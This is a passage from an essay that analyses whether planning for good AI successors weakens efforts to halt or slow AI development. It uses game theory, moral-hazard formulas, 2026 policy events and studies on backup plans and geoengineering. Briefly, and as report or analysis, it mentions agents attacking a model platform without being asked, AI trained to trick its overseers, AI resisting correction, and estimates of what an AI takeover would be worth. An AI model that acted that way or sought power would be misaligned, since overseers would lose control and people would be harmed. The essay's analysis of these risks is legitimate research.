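The signalling argument assumes that a halt could happen if people expected it to. Many people deny this. The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational government or company would choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was.

The essay's main reason is that the race has an end. In a repeated game, players can sustain cooperation because anyone who cheats now loses the benefits of cooperation later. But the first to build a sufficiently capable AI might get so far ahead that its rivals would give up, and it would then have no later losses to fear from cheating. The essay overstates this by saying that cooperation requires some chance of the game going on forever. A game with a 1% chance of ending each round will certainly end at some point, yet its players can still do well by cooperating. A better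 version of the argument, given in a footnote, is that this game ends because a player chooses to end it and gains by doing so.

The essay adds that cheating would be hard to detect. Everyone would know within minutes if someone used a nuclear bomb, but a dangerous research programme may look like ordinary software development until it succeeds. The essay then recommends choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what you got and the most you could have got. Under this rule a government should cheat, because if it pauses it could be permanently subordinated by a rival that has secretly built superintelligence, whereas if it cheats it risks only sanctions or perhaps a military strike.

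A commenter replied that the AI might be the only winner, in which case the cheat loses along with everybody else and has no reason to cheat sooner rather than later. The essay's author granted that winning the race then becomes a gamble, but thought this made the problem harder. The risk of losing to the AI instead removes much of the case for cheating. If a government that builds superintelligence may lose everything it would have kept under a pause, its worst-case regret from cheating is far larger than a sanction, and the rule no longer clearly favours cheating. The essay's conclusion therefore holds for governments that care mainly about being beaten by a rival, but not "regardless of how dangerous" governments think superintelligence is.

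The essay does little to support critics of successor planning in any case. If governments will race regardless of what they expect of one another, a signal that lowers those expectations doesn't make a halt less likely.

Antra argues on more practical grounds that a state gains little from hidden weapons of mass destruction, because they deter only enemies who know about them, but can benefit from hidden AI every day. Antra doubts that anyone could regulate the training of new models for more than three or four years before somebody defected, and expects politicians to turn even a sensible plan into bad regulation. One expert told CNA, in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

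People who think a halt is possible point to earlier cases of restraint. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had worked out safety rules.

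These cases show that rivals do sometimes give up a dangerous technology, but each was easier than halting AI. The powers that stopped atmospheric tests went on testing underground. The United States had more effective weapons than germs, so it could give up germ weapons without much assurance that its rivals would do the same, and the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme running after it signed the treaty. AI is already both profitable and militarily useful, and nobody has an obvious substitute for it.

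### How an agreement could supply assurance

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would cover a repeat of the run that produced the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴.

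Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory and look for those already sold. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If this continued for five years, a training run that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 4 × 10²¹, too few to be monitored at all. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and the world had a safer way to proceed.

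Scher and colleagues think partial restraint would achieve little. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without making others comply, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, which is meant to assure each side that the other has no secret project.

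In the game above, verification helps even if nobody becomes more trusting. Suppose inspectors would catch cheating early enough for a restrained government to start racing again, so that restraint yields 4 instead of 0 when the others race. Restraint is then worth 10p + 4(1 − p), which exceeds 6 whenever p is above one third. A fall in expectations from 0.65 to 0.55 would no longer make racing the better choice. Merton similarly thought that institutions could stop self-fulfilling prophecies, and cited the fall in American bank failures after the government began to insure deposits. A halt that depends on goodwill is much more vulnerable to pessimistic talk than one with inspectors.

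But governments have to agree on inspectors first, and pessimism could stop them from trying. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures that are easy to adopt, and adding stricter terms as trust grows. They also say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. If candid forecasts make a halt less likely, this one should do more harm than Christiano's essay, which makes no prediction about a halt. Yet few people would accuse MIRI of undermining the cause, because the paper also offers a plan for reaching an agreement.

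Another proposal is to build the halt into the hardware. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year stop to training new frontier models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make chips that are efficient only at running existing models. The plan relies on the very small number of companies at key points in the chip supply chain. It would reduce the need for trust over time, although existing training chips would still be a problem.

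### Where a halt stands

By the end of November 2026, the main AI companies and both governments were talking about limits on AI, but none had proposed a halt. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* had appeared in July. That month, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cited the attack as a reason to slow down.

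Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two need others to join. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting model training. Later in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with technology companies, advocated measures similar to his first step.

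In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His claim that it is infeasible is a forecast about what others will do, and a credible treaty might change his mind. His view that it is undesirable would be harder to change. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which a verified halt would address, but he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Someone who holds those views might decline to halt even if certain that everyone else would. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

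A slower pace looks more like an assurance game. Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that OpenAI wanted common standards so that companies that took longer over safety would not lose out to faster competitors. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. So companies will restrain themselves a little on their own, but greater restraint seems to depend on what they expect their rivals to do.

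Amodei says that companies influence one another. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also leads others to pursue it. If so, a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic will stop can look at what Anthropic builds and what Amodei writes about pauses, and would learn very little more from a paper on good successors.

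Some American politicians want to go much further than the companies. In September, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. Representative Greg Casar, who proposed the bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, renewed the call after Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a law would bind only the United States unless other countries passed similar ones.

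US–China relations changed quickly during the autumn. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 19 November Donald Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). The next day he announced that he and Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

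In an interview that AsiaOne covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. He said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week. Xi's stated aim was to keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state news agency report that Rediff quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both governments may sincerely want this and still race to build more capable models, because a rule about who approves military strikes doesn't limit how capable those models can be.

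Each government therefore probably puts the chance of the other joining a halt well below any plausible threshold. If so, successor planning can do little harm to the prospects of a halt at present, because the governments hardly expect restraint from each other anyway. It could do more harm to an agreement on a slower pace, which is closer to being reached. Planners also cannot rely on expectations staying low. Trump went from rejecting controls to announcing joint guardrails within a day, and another serious incident could bring a halt within reach sooner than a deep pessimist expects.

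### When preparation raises the alarm

Preparing for loss of control also shows that the planner thinks it could happen. People who take that judgment seriously may see racing as more dangerous than they had thought, and press harder for a halt. Supporters of civil defence could make a similar argument about fallout shelters.

The assurance game can represent both effects. Suppose that news of successor planning reduces a government's estimate of the chance that others will show restraint, from 0.65 to 0.55, but also makes racing look more dangerous, so that its perceived payoff falls from 6 to 5. Restraint is now worth 5.5, so the government still restrains itself. If the payoff from racing had fallen only to 5.8, it would have raced. Whether planning helps or harms a halt therefore depends on whether it lowers the perceived payoff from racing by more than it lowers the expected payoff from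 restraint.

The events of 2026 suggest that alarm can have a large effect. The author who talked to antra thought a pause or slowdown "pretty likely" after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and Amodei became convinced that AI companies had to slow down. Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders would be willing to act if they understood the risk. If so, almost anything that makes the danger vivid should help.

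Successor planning is unlikely to be a very good warning about AI takeover, because it concentrates on the takeovers that would be least bad. An attack by a swarm of agents is far more alarming than an argument about which AI systems would have worthwhile lives. The warning would be more persuasive if the planning came from an AI company, since a company that sells AI has a strong incentive to play down the chance of losing control of it. But rivals would also learn more about whether a company means to stop from its own planning than from anyone else's.

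Funding research on successors shows the company's rivals that it is frightened, but what else they conclude may depend on what it says about a halt at the same time. If it publishes the terms on which it would join one, they learn that they could persuade it to stop. If it calls a halt infeasible, they learn that it will carry on anyway, which gives them very little reason to stop.

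## Whether a better fallback weakens the effort to prevent loss of control

The prevention charge is that people could do less to prevent a loss of control if losing control to a good successor seemed less terrible. A government might then do less to bring about a halt, even if it were sure that every other government would join. Critics usually call this worry moral hazard, a term that has a narrower meaning in insurance, where it began, than in most arguments about AI.

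### Moral hazard in insurance

Nineteenth-century insurers used the term "moral hazard" for the risk that a policy would make its holder careless or dishonest. "Moral" referred at least partly to character. In the worst case, an owner would insure a failing warehouse and then set fire to it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed moral hazard in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). He wrote that the policyholder would ideally have no control over the event that the policy covers, but careless people have more fires, and insured patients tend to want more treatment. Insurers had responded with coinsurance, which makes patients pay part of each bill. Arrow thought that doctors also acted as a check, because they had to certify that treatment was necessary, though a doctor might prescribe a private nurse to please a patient. He still called the case for insurance "overwhelming".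 Moral hazard was a minor part of his article, and *From neoclassical theory to mainstream modeling* traces how it moved from there to the core of economics.

Mark Pauly, replying to Arrow in 1968, attributed the extra demand for treatment to "rational economic behavior" rather than "moral perfidy". Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* reproduces the passage. Each patient gets the whole benefit of his own extra treatment, while everyone who buys the insurance shares the cost. They might all be better off if everyone used less treatment, but no single patient has a reason to. Pauly concluded that some medical costs should go uninsured even if everybody dislikes risk, and Arrow conceded the point in print.

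Lavazza and Vilaça compared artificial successors to an insurance policy, but a better successor would be more like a sprinkler system. Insurance moves a loss from the householder to the insurer, while sprinklers make the loss itself smaller, which economists call self-insurance. A householder with sprinklers may well be less careful with candles, but no insurer pays for the damage. He bears all of it himself unless he lives in a terrace, where his neighbours bear some of it.

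The man in the field is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels safer. Drivers with better brakes may brake later for the same reason. Moral hazard in Pauly's strict sense also requires someone else to pay part of the cost. In politics, one policy can displace another even if nobody feels safer. A minister who has used up her budget and her colleagues' patience on flood relief may have no money or support left for flood walls.

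Critics of successor planning tend to treat these mechanisms as one, although they call for different remedies. Making developers liable for the danger they create would reduce moral hazard in the strict sense, but it would not stop a minister from counting a grant for successor research as her policy for preventing loss of control.

### Whose effort would fall

Developers do some alignment work because customers won't pay for an AI that ignores them, and a better fallback doesn't change that motive. Their willingness to give up revenue is easier to weaken. A company that delays a training run for safety loses money every week, and it accepts that loss largely because it fears what an uncontrolled AI would do. But outsiders can see a delay. Arrow suspected that surgery was less prone to moral hazard than general practice because other people were watching. Similarly, a developer would find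 it harder to abandon a public commitment than to let its researchers become less attentive.

Governments have less reason to relax. A president is unlikely to take much comfort in the good values of an AI that removes him from power. If he gives the fallback no weight, improving it cannot change how hard he tries to prevent loss of control. The more realistic danger seems to be that successor research takes the place of prevention, since he could fund an institute for it and tell voters that he had acted on AI risk.

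Many campaigners for a halt to AI development fear that AI will kill them and their children, and they would not be consoled if it then created a flourishing civilisation. Campaigners who care chiefly about the very long-run future are the most likely to ease their efforts, because a good successor would protect some of what they care about.

Even without becoming complacent, donors could give less to prevention, which was Erler's worry about resources. How much prevention loses depends on where the money and people would otherwise have gone. For example, a philosopher of consciousness who takes a grant to study successors would probably not have designed chip inspections otherwise.

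### The break-even formula

Even if planning does weaken prevention, it may do more good than harm. Let a future in which humanity keeps control be worth 1, and let p now be the probability that this happens. A future after loss of control is worth u without successor planning and u + g with it. Planning also lowers the probability of keeping control by d. The expected value of the future is then:

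- without planning: p + (1 − p)u
- with planning: (p − d) + (1 − p + d)(u + g)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the net effect of planning:

(1 − p)g − d(1 − u − g)

The first term is the benefit in cases where humanity would have lost control anyway and gets a better successor. The second is the harm in cases where humanity would have kept control but for the planning, and gets a successor worth u + g instead of a future worth 1. As long as u + g is less than 1, planning does net harm when

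d > (1 − p)g / (1 − u − g)

Suppose a takeover would be worth 0.1 and planning raises this to 0.12, so u = 0.1 and g = 0.02. If the chance of keeping control is p = 0.5, the limit is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1 percentage points. Planning does net harm if it cuts that chance from 50% to below about 48.9%, and a modest loss of political will might do that. If p = 0.05, the limit is 0.019/0.88, or about 2.2 points. Planning then does net harm only if it cuts the chance of keeping control by more than about 43%, from 5% to below about 2.8%.

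To judge whether falls of this size are likely, we can compare them with the fall in what humanity stands to lose. Planning reduces this stake, 1 − u, from 0.9 to 0.88, or by 2.2%. At p = 0.5, planning does net harm if the lower stake reduces the chance of keeping control by more than 2.3% of its original value, which is about the same proportional fall. At p = 0.05, the proportional fall in the chance has to be about nineteen times the fall in the stake, while at p = 0.9 about a ninth is enough. When g is small, this ratio is roughly (1 − p)/p, whatever u and g are. The prevention charge is therefore much stronger against planners who think humanity will probably keep control than against deep pessimists.

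People need not respond in proportion to the stakes, however. Arnott and Stiglitz showed in *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* that, in a standard model of insurance, a policyholder's effort can jump as the terms of coverage change, and may not always move in the same direction. A slightly better fallback might likewise lead a government to switch policies, or have no effect.

### What the model leaves out

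The value u describes the whole future, which could last for billions of years, so what happens to people alive now barely affects it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill around half of the people alive now. A future could score well on the model even if it began with billions of deaths. Someone who cares only about those deaths, and thinks planning would not prevent any, should set g to zero and count any fall in p as a net harm.

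The model also treats d as a loss, but some successor planning might make humanity more likely to keep control, which would make d negative. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares two ways of training an AI to write software. Developers could give it solitary tasks that a computer marks automatically, or they could place it in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes assess whether it behaved decently. He expects the second method to make the AI less likely to attempt a takeover, and more likely to create a good future if it succeeded.

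Giving an AI good values could also make it harder to control. Davidson notes that even today's friendly systems care about things, such as human welfare, that could give them reasons to seek power. An AI with its own ambitions for the future may accept correction less readily than one without them. This would lower p even if people tried just as hard to prevent loss of control, so it isn't moral hazard, but the same formula applies.

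Finally, in the model, human control has the same value however long humanity takes to build advanced AI. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more if advanced AI arrived after a medium delay than if it arrived soon, mainly because an early arrival makes extreme concentrations of power more likely. It also estimates that the future would be worth less after a long delay than after a short one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. On those estimates, a halt could raise or lower the value of human control, depending on how long the halt lasted.

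### Why a single rational actor cannot lose

If one rational actor decides how hard to try to keep control, bears the whole burden of that effort, and suffers the whole loss if it fails, then a better fallback never makes that actor worse off, even if it tries less hard as a result. The actor can always keep its effort the same and gain (1 − p)g in expectation, where p is the probability of keeping control and g is the improvement in the fallback. It will reduce its effort only if it expects to do even better by doing so.

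This differs from the break-even formula, on which a large enough fall in p makes planning harmful, because the formula ignores the cost of effort. Suppose the actor can raise its chance of keeping control from 48.5% to 50% at a cost of 0.0133, perhaps in money and delay. With u at 0.1, the extra effort is worth 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.0135, so the actor makes it. Once planning has raised the value of a takeover to 0.12, the effort is worth only 0.0132, and the actor stops. The chance of keeping control falls by 1.5 points, which is over the limit of 1.1, and the expected value of the future falls from 0.55 to about 0.547. But the actor also saves 0.0133, so overall it is better off by about 0.010.

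People do sometimes give up their own fallbacks. A writer may quit his day job because he knows he will never finish his novel while he has it. This helps him only because he can't rely on himself to do what he thinks best, and Professor Procrastinate might benefit from giving up a fallback for the same reason. A rational actor doesn't have this problem. The result also doesn't cover an actor that gives up a fallback to influence what other people expect.

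A critic therefore has to explain why the people deciding how hard to prevent loss of control are unlike the single actor. They may be wrong about how good the fallback is. Suppose an actor can raise its chance of keeping control from 30% to 50% by giving up 0.1 in value, and that planning has again raised the value of a takeover from 0.1 to 0.12. If the actor believes the new value is 0.6, it thinks the effort is worth only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and doesn't make it. Entirely because of its false belief, it ends up with 0.384, when it would have had 0.45 if nobody had planned for successors.

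People seem quite likely to overestimate how good a successor an AI would be. Christiano warned that developers would be able to build systems that seem very sympathetic, and a company has obvious reasons to think well of its own product. People planning for successors could reduce the danger by publishing unflattering results. A study that found a popular model would make a terrible successor would presumably lead people to work harder to keep control of it.

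The decision-makers may also value successors differently from the people they put at risk. The head of a company might sincerely think that a future run by his AI would be worth 0.9, while most of the public thinks it would be worth nothing. Taking large risks would not be a mistake by his own standards, but the public would bear most of those risks without having agreed to his valuation.

### A developer that gains from racing

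Even a developer with accurate beliefs and ordinary values may bear only part of the loss from an AI takeover. Its owners and staff would keep the profits from racing, and though they would suffer from a takeover like everyone else, most of the loss would fall on other people and on future generations.

Suppose racing would lower humanity's chance of keeping control from 50% to 40%. If a future under human control is worth 1 and a takeover is worth u = 0.1, racing lowers the expected value of the future by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The developer counts a tenth of that loss, 0.009, which is more than the 0.0089 it would gain from racing, so it holds back. Planning then raises u to 0.12. The developer's share of the expected loss falls to 0.0088, so it races, and the expected value of the future falls from 0.55 to 0.472. If the developer had continued to hold back, planning would have raised the expected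 value to 0.56.

This is a case of moral hazard, and the harm is nearly eight times the benefit that planning would otherwise have brought. But it happens only if the developer's gain from racing is between 0.0088 and 0.009. A developer that would gain 0.02 would race with or without planning, and planning then raises the value of the future from 0.46 to 0.472. A developer that would gain only 0.005 holds back either way.

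Few companies are likely to be so undecided about whether to race that planning for a better fallback would change their choice. But companies constantly make smaller decisions, such as whether to delay a release by another month, and some of these will be close. Planning could lead them to make the wrong choice in a few of those cases.

Most of the danger in the example arises because the developer counts only a tenth of the loss, as Pauly's patients count only a small part of their bills. Planning for successors changes the amount the developer counts by about 2%. If a law made it bear a fifth of the loss instead, it would count 0.0176 even with the better fallback, which is comfortably enough to make it hold back. Insurers use coinsurance for the same purpose. A critic worried about moral hazard among developers would gain more from a liability law than from stopping research on successors.

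### Published estimates of what a takeover would be worth

Writers on AI risk have often assumed that a takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future, but Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this a separate premise. Carlsmith first concludes that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, then adds that this would be an existential catastrophe, though he discusses that step only briefly.

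In a December 2023 discussion under Matthew Barnett's forum post *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value that humans would, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%. Barnett found this ranking bizarre, because AI systems learn from human data and aliens do not. Greenblatt replied that a successful takeover is strong evidence that the developers failed to give the AI the values they wanted. He also described a training process that rewards an AI for tricking its overseers, though he thought that scenario somewhat worse than the typical one.

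Barnett's own figures were 15% for unaligned AI built immediately and 100% for aligned AI built immediately. So the two men gave similar answers, though they had seemed to disagree. But Barnett hadn't thought much about his exact numbers, and Greenblatt had spent about a day on the question. Greenblatt guessed that the people whose judgement he would trust had done less than three years of work on it in total.

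In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups misaligned takeover with extinction as a future of roughly zero value. But he measures value against the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and he expects a future that avoids such catastrophes to reach less than 10% of that. On this scale, a takeover worth 3% would be close to zero but still worth 30% as much as a human-controlled future worth 10%. He also allows that AI systems that found the right moral view and acted on it might bring about a nearly ideal future. Such successors would be worth far more than 1 in the model, so losing control to them would be a gain.

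Davidson compares an AI takeover with a takeover by one person or a small group using AI, and leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad. He reasons that developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, and that the sort of person who seizes the world is likely to be worse than average and perhaps sadistic. He admits that an AI that does so is also likely to be worse than the average AI, and that AI values could vary more than human ones. But he thinks a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, and would be weaker evidence about whether its other values were good. His optimism relies partly on how pleasant current systems are, though he recognises that developers may train future ones mostly on automated tasks that reward success. He presents his conclusions as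 tentative.

This complicates the assumption that human control is worth 1, though it doesn't give a value for u, because a human dictatorship is a low standard. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* found it embarrassing that the community had thought so little about whether a typical future under human control would be good, and was not confident that one run by the US government would be. If some human-controlled futures are very bad, the average one is worth less, and takeovers look better by comparison.

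### How much depends on u and g

The table shows how far planning could reduce the chance of keeping control, in percentage points, before it did net harm.

| Value of takeover (u) | Improvement from planning (g) | Limit if p = 5% | Limit if p = 50% | Limit if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
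| 0.1 | 0.225 | none | 16.7 | 3.3 |

The first three rows cover most of the published range for u, and their limits differ by less than half. The limits in the last two rows differ by a factor of 300. So the answer depends mainly on how much planning would improve the outcome of a takeover, but the estimates above are of how much a takeover would be worth without planning.

The nearest thing to an estimate of g is Christiano's guess that plan B recovers about 25% of the lost value. If this describes what planning could achieve, and u is 0.1, then g is 0.225, as in the last row. At p = 5% there is no limit, because planning would be worthwhile even if it eliminated humanity's chance of keeping control. This is true whenever g is greater than p(1 − u). But Christiano had very little confidence in his figure, and a g of 0.001 is as easy to defend as 0.225.

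Work aimed only at preventing the worst futures might have a surprisingly large g. Suppose one takeover in twenty would lead to a future so full of suffering that it would be as bad as human control would be good, giving it a value of −1. Turning those futures into empty ones, worth 0, would raise the average value of a takeover by 0.05. MacAskill would give bads like suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods, which would raise the figure further. This sort of planning also seems less likely to make people complacent, since few would be reassured by a takeover that merely avoids mass torture.

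Planning for successors should have little direct effect on support for a pause among people who already care mainly about the long-run future. Greenblatt suggested that such a person would want a pause to continue until another year would reduce the chance of doom by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. If planning makes doom 2.2% less bad, a threshold of 0.1 points rises to about 0.102, so the pause should end very slightly sooner.

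Barnett looks more like the person critics have in mind. He thinks that an AI takeover would preserve some value, and in a 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* he wrote that his views on AI risk make him less likely to support heavy regulation. But his figures suggest that the value he places on successors has little effect on his view of regulation. He valued aligned AI built in a hundred years at only 50%, largely because the people and communities he cares about would mostly be gone, and unaligned AI at 15%. On these numbers, even a century-long halt that guaranteed alignment would be worse than going ahead if the chance of alignment now was above 41%. If successor planning raised his value for unaligned AI to 17%, this threshold would fall to 40%. If he instead valued aligned AI in a hundred years at 90%, the threshold would rise to 88%.

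## What evidence from other fields shows

Calculations like these show how much a better fallback should change someone's view of a halt, but people don't always react as they should. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people react to successor planning. The obvious test is to tell some people about research on good successors and others about something else, then compare how strongly the two groups support a halt.

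A test of successor planning could take most of its design from existing surveys about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some read that there were safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some read that there were none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. However, these safeguards protect the AI from pain and do nothing for humans who have lost control.

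Respondents in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) rated their support for slowing AI development and for three bans: on AI smarter than humans, on the data centres that could train it, and on sentient machines. The researchers averaged the answers about the bans. A test of how reading about successor planning affects these views should keep the sentience question separate, because reading that a good successor might need to be conscious could change people's answers to that question alone.

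The experiment would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting a fall of one point would take nearly 40,000 in each. By the break-even formula, a fall of about one point in humanity's chance of keeping control can make planning harmful. Experiments of ordinary size are therefore more useful for learning when people relax than for settling whether successor planning does net harm.

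### Backup plans for personal goals

In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) gave people jumbled sentences to unscramble and promised a reward for doing well. Before starting, some participants had to think about what they would do if they missed the reward. Those working for a free snack, for example, thought of other places to find free food on campus. This took no time away from the task, but in all four experiments those who had thought about a backup plan solved fewer sentences.

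| Reward | Participants | Sentences solved without a backup plan | Sentences solved with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A snack | 160 | 4.48 | 4.21 |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 119 | 7.23 | 6.67 |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 368 | 7.14 | 6.80 |
| One dollar | 134 | 3.32 | 2.38 |

The two experiments with the five-minute reward each had a third group, which in one experiment read about easy ways to save five minutes but made no plan, and in the other listed things they might do with five spare minutes. Both groups did about as well as people who went straight to the task, so neither being reminded of other ways to save time nor being tired from making a list seems to explain the result. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan said they wanted the dollar less, and this accounted for between a quarter and a third of the difference in scores.

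The evidence is weaker than four successes out of four might suggest. Three of the six comparisons with a control group are barely statistically significant, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, and results like that often disappear in larger repeats of the experiment. No large preregistered replication seems to have appeared. Another team reported similar drawbacks in a ball-throwing task in *First Evidence for the Backup Plan Paradox*, but called its results preliminary.

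Even if the effect is real, Shin and Milkman expect it only where success depends on effort. They suggest that a backup plan may do less harm if it is much less attractive than the original goal, if someone else made it, or if the person is sure they want the goal. All three conditions fit a typical campaigner for a halt who hears that philosophers are studying good successors, but none fits an AI company that makes its own plan, likes the system it has built, and was never sure it wanted to stop.

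In UW–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin advises putting off a backup plan until you have done everything you can to reach the goal. This makes sense for a student who can look for other jobs after a rejection, but not for successor planning, because it is too late to plan once humans have lost control.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove greenhouse gases, and it might damage the ozone layer or change rainfall. Critics have long worried that the mere prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and some oppose even researching it for this reason. Social scientists have tested this argument many times, and it closely resembles the prevention charge.

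*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk 2016) reports a 2015 experiment in which 658 Germans each received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 each. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, while those who had also read about spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet bought 4.6. This difference could be due to chance, but it rose to nearly 0.8 and became statistically significant after Merk adjusted for people's attitudes and backgrounds. Of those who read about the spraying, 42% said they were now more alarmed about climate change and 3% said they were less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so Merk suspects that buyers wanted to make the spraying less likely.

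Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax that cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 65.5% among people who had not read about geoengineering and 68.7% among those who had. Again, the simple difference could be due to chance, but the adjusted difference of 3.5 points was just statistically significant. All of the increase came from people with egalitarian or communitarian values, while support hardly changed among those who favoured hierarchy or individualism.

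These results are often cited as evidence that geoengineering makes people do more to cut emissions, but both depend on a questionable adjustment. Merk adjusted for how effective people thought offsets were, and Cherry and colleagues for how effective people thought the tax would be. In both experiments, people gave these opinions after reading about geoengineering. The reading may have changed their opinions, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the comparison. Merk also excluded 375 people who finished in under twelve minutes, but what people had to read may have affected how fast they finished. The unadjusted figures are safer and show no clear change in either direction. The American figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about one point in support for the tax to a rise of about eight.

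Later experiments have mostly found little effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 Americans a text on geoengineering, ordinary climate policy or racism, along with texts on abortion and gene editing to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities, click links to petitions, and give their views on a carbon tax. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests gave evidence against any sizeable effect.

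Among 2,509 Americans in April 2024, reading balanced information about geoengineering did not significantly change which climate policies people favoured, though it made them less confident that technology could solve climate change without emissions cuts. Among about 340,000 Facebook users, mentioning geoengineering in climate messages did little to change support for a large environmental charity unless the messenger or framing was extreme.

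People seem to relax when they are told that a fallback will solve most of the problem. Cherry and colleagues describe an experiment by Raimi and others in which support for emissions cuts fell when geoengineering was presented as a major solution. Saying that good successors would make losing control tolerable may therefore do more damage than describing them as a way to salvage something from a disaster.

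#### Geoengineering in games

The results of surveys about geoengineering depend on what researchers tell respondents about it. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes a game that avoids some of this problem. The game also appears in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). Four "citizens" each start with 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and lose everything in a disaster unless together they pay 160 tokens. A fifth player, the policymaker, can use geoengineering at no cost. It has a 10% to 90% chance of stopping the disaster by itself, and only the policymaker knows the exact figure. The citizens learn whether the policymaker has used it, then decide how much to pay.

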